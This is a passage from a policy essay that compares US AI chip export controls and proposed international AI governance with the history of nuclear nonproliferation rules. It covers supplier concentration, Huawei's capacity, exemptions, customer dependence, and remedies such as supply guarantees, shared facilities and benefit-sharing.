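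The best defence of unequal access is that the technology is dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, limits on who may train such models would also protect countries that could never train one. Kissinger made the same argument about the neighbours of new nuclear powers. The argument is harder to apply to AI, partly because governments disagree about the risk and partly because the restriction deprives the buyer of more. A nuclear supplier can sell a reactor and withhold enrichment, but the same chips that train an AI model can also run it for hospitals and businesses. Hickey, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that inspection will depend on making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. Belfield would restrict only large quantities of the best chips, but he acknowledges that running models on a large scale needs them too. The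 danger can therefore justify limits on training the most powerful models much more easily than limits on chips in general.

### Fewer sellers

Cost would have kept most countries out of uranium enrichment anyway, and the rules mattered for the few that could have reached a workable scale. The AI market was concentrated before anybody proposed a treaty. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He attributes the small number of chip suppliers to decades of work and trillions of dollars of investment.

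Training the best models is also expensive. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100s, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. At that price, most countries would have no company able to compete even if the US abolished its export rules.

The case for the complaint rests on Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Nobody can observe the enrichment companies that nonproliferation rules may have prevented, but Huawei has products, a published roadmap and interested customers, and outsiders can estimate how much export controls hold it back. The controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors in a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data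 to an AI processor.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. How much Huawei can sell depends heavily on foreign parts. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies, which it had stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

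The second claim is therefore better supported for AI chips than it was for enrichment, at least in China's case. Some supporters of the controls count the loss of a competitor as a benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China partly because China could then build data centres around the world "that compete with U.S. AI infrastructure". That competition would be for political influence as well as revenue, so the argument isn't purely commercial. But a recipient who suspects that security rules protect American companies could cite it as evidence.

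The claim is much weaker for the models themselves. A reactor builder has to build each reactor, whereas anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every company with enough chips can offer it to customers. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, point out that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that depend on hardware. A cartel trying to restrict models would have to stop every member, and every Chinese developer, from publishing a good one.

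### Companies that use or write the rules

Westinghouse could obstruct KHNP because the US government would accept a filing only from an American company, and Westinghouse was bidding for the same reactors. American chip rules have no such step, so the condition that made the third claim true in nuclear trade is missing. An exporter that wants to send chips to a Malaysian cloud company applies to BIS and does not need a form from Google.

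AI companies have more influence than nuclear suppliers over what the rules contain. Most are private, and they propose rules in public. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an oversight body similar to the IAEA. In 2025, Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia opposed them. Under Belfield's proposal, the first international standards would draw on safety policies that developers have already published, so a new AI developer would have to meet standards designed around much larger companies. The NSG's black-box condition similarly required what Urenco was already doing.

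The companies have a reasonable defence. Few people outside them know enough to write technical standards, and strict ones would bind the existing leaders too. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He also expects compliance to cost little compared with training a leading model, and smaller developers would fall below the threshold.

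The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia gains from every additional customer, but a developer that buys chips may gain when its rivals cannot get them. This makes an industry-wide cartel unlikely, though each company can still lobby for the rule that suits it.

AI developers can also exclude competitors without help from export law. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November 2026, American developers and the US government acted against methods that Chinese companies had relied on. One of these methods is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that blocks distillation protects its product and may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Like Urenco's sealed centrifuges, the measure serves both purposes, and the developer would probably adopt it for the commercial reason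 alone.

### Exceptions for customers and for home companies

India obtained its nuclear exemption when exporters wanted its market and it had orders to offer. The same condition is easily met in AI, as the approvals for large Gulf buyers showed. The chip rule of November 2026 supports the fourth claim even more strongly than the Indian exemption does, because its exception for Malaysia and four other countries benefits only companies headquartered in the United States. The Indian exemption opened a market to sellers from every NSG country.

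*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes another exemption, for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. These systems are less worrying than a large general model, so there is a security reason to exempt them. The exemption probably also lets data centres keep some of their Chinese customers.

The government can answer that diversion is a real problem. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and that the company serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. That is a good reason to check exports to Malaysia, but it does not explain why a French or Japanese cloud company should need a licence when an American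 one with equally strict controls does not.

### Dependence on a seller that can stop

Nuclear customers depended on their suppliers less than they feared. India lost electricity when the US stopped fuelling the Tarapur plant, but it found other fuel suppliers and had other sources of power. A utility can also store two years of fuel at modest cost.

An AI customer's dependence on its supplier varies with what it buys. A supplier can cut off a company that rents computing power or uses a model over the internet within a day. A government that owns its chips can keep using them after the seller refuses to supply more, whereas a reactor needs new fuel to keep running. But the chips soon fall behind newer ones, so a stockpile protects the government for only a few years. Owning chips would protect it much less if they needed regular permission from abroad to keep working, as they could under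 one option in Belfield's plan.

Changing suppliers is difficult too. Programmers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's own system, and the Chinese equivalents are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Utilities with Russian-designed reactors are in a similar position, and their first change of fuel supplier took much longer than later ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them, so AI customers may see the same pattern sooner.

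Published models give AI customers a protection that nuclear buyers never had, since nobody can take back a copy that a customer has already downloaded. Most of the best published models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by months. One newsletter writer, Michael Parekh (2026), estimates the gap at nine months, up from three to six. A country that lost access to the leading American models would therefore still have AI that is only months behind.

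People who stress the danger of dependence reply that AI may have no real substitute, whereas electricity can come from coal, gas or sunlight. How much this matters depends on the task. Last year's model will usually be good enough for a tax office or a school, but it may be useless for defending a bank's computers against an attacker with this year's model. If the leading models also speed up research, a lead of a few months could become more valuable each year.

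The published models also depend on the US more than they appear to. Chinese developers have trained them partly on Nvidia chips rented abroad and on the outputs of American models, and the US is now restricting both. If that slows the Chinese developers, restrictions aimed at China will also weaken the alternative available to countries such as Brazil. The fifth claim could therefore become more accurate for AI than it was for nuclear power, especially for countries that rent everything. For now, the published models make the problem less serious than the comparison with electricity suggests.

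### Huawei as a second supplier

Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market predicts that buyers will get better terms when there is a second seller. How much Huawei can improve terms for buyers of AI chips depends partly on how many chips it can spare.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent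 of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Most countries want much less than that. Horinger already has more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have let all the ordinary buyers in a middle-group country import over three years. If Huawei exported everything it made in 2026, it could fill the caps of about 18 such countries. It is unlikely to export more than a fraction, because Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects that shortage to get worse. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase in Huawei's production would reach half of what Nvidia is making this year, so the Council's claim that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output looks too pessimistic.

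Egypt's experience suggests that a rival supplier can help a buyer without delivering anything. In August 2026 Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department began assembling a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

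Huawei offered very few chips. If they were 910Cs, they would have matched about 1,500 H100s, fewer than the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import in a year without a licence. The American project is much larger, though $1 billion would buy only a fraction of the chips it could hold, since Horinger's 170 megawatts cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Egypt might have chosen Nvidia anyway, but the State Department is unlikely to have put together a bid so quickly if no Chinese company had been interested.

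Malaysia may go further by choosing Huawei for a $494 million project intended to give it more control over national data. It was leaning towards Huawei in September, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), but had not announced a supplier when Wang (2026) reported on the project the next day in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

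The table shows what Malaysia could buy if it spent that whole budget on chips. It uses Epoch AI's assumed prices. For Huawei, it uses the specifications of the newest model, the 950DT, instead of the older 910C that Malaysia was considering.

| | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Number of chips | 24,700 | 12,350 |
| Calculations per second, in quintillions (lowest precision) | 49 | 167 |
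| Data read from memory per second, in terabytes | 98,800 | 98,800 |

Training a model depends heavily on calculating speed, and Nvidia's chips offer 3.4 times as much of it for the money as Huawei's. Running a model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The two are about equal there by specification, though Nvidia's better software would give it an advantage in practice. Even so, a government that only wants to run published models could do reasonably well with Huawei's chips, while one that hopes to train a leading model could not.

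In the next few years, Huawei is more likely to weaken the tiers by improving buyers' bargaining position than by selling them chips. Countries that Washington wants to win over will gain most. Those that rely on Huawei may end up in a different kind of lower tier, able to use AI but poorly equipped to develop it. They may also attract American attention. The Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or trade blacklisting. Malaysia came under the new licensing rule two months after the reports about Huawei, but the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips is enough to explain this. As of June, Huawei was also considering deploying its chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*), so more governments may soon face the same choice.

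### Guaranteed access

Several remedies from nuclear trade could also apply to AI, including a guarantee of supply. To be useful, the guarantee would have to reserve computing capacity in working data centres, preferably run by companies from several countries, and keep copies of capable models that a customer could continue using if a supplier cut off access. A store of chips would not work like a fuel bank because the chips would age too quickly.

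Cloud companies would have to hold capacity they could otherwise sell and give up some of their freedom to refuse customers. Model developers would have to deposit weights with someone else, which they would resist because a thief needs to copy them only once. The American government would have to promise not to block deliveries, but a later law can override even a binding promise, as happened with Tarapur. The reserve's conditions of use would matter as much as its capacity. The IAEA's fuel bank could not have helped India or Iran, and an AI reserve that excluded every country in a dispute with Washington would have the same fault.

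A well-designed guarantee would address the complaint about dependence. It would not change unequal rights or the number of sellers, and governments could use it to argue that other countries don't need their own AI industry.

### Shared facilities

Joint ownership has a mixed record in nuclear trade. Urenco gave the Netherlands and Germany a real share in enrichment, including plants on their own soil. Iran owned 10% of Eurodif but got no uranium from it after falling out with France. A government that bought a share of a data centre in Texas could lose access in the same way if it fell out with the United States. A jointly owned centre on its own territory would be worth much more to it, provided the chips could run without permission from abroad.

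The supplier's difficulty would be that models are easy to copy. Urenco can deliver a sealed centrifuge, but a host country with physical control of a data centre might extract the model. Developers would want an equivalent of the sealed centrifuge, such as a protected area inside each chip that the host cannot read. The host could then use a model without learning how to make one, just as the NSG's rules allow a buyer to use an enrichment plant without learning how to build one.

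Belfield's joint project for the US and its allies would require far more from the companies. It would train the most advanced models at shared, heavily guarded sites and eventually absorb the companies' own projects. Allied governments would share in decisions that a few American companies now make. Countries outside the project would have one seller instead of several, so for them the remedy would worsen one of the problems in the complaint.

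### A right to benefits and a say in the rules

Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements often attract members by offering benefits. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear technology, and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would do something similar for AI. Another proposal in Hatz's review, the "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues, would too. It would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the gains.

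Companies could contribute free or discounted access, training for local engineers, or a share of revenue. AI suppliers could afford to be more generous than nuclear ones, because copying a model costs almost nothing and they would pay only for the chips and electricity to run it. These contributions would compensate countries without giving them any more right to develop AI, and the companies would gain customers who learn to depend on their products. The Non-Aligned countries value the IAEA's assistance, but after fifty years of it they still complain about the NSG.

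A vote would come closer to what they have asked for. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22 with regional balance in mind. Brazil and Argentina won a milder rule on inspections in 2011 because they had votes in the NSG. An AI agency with a similar board would require companies to accept standards that their customers' governments had helped write. The best argument against such an agency is that it would probably work more slowly than AI develops.

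The easiest remedy would be to change who qualifies for exemptions. The nuclear suppliers had no way to enforce their 1975 agreement not to use consent for commercial advantage. The US could do better with chips by offering the same exemption to any company that meets the same security and reporting standards, wherever it has its headquarters. American cloud companies would lose an advantage over their competitors, and BIS would have to inspect more foreign firms. If the purpose of the exemption is to keep chips out of China, neither drawback is a strong reason to refuse.
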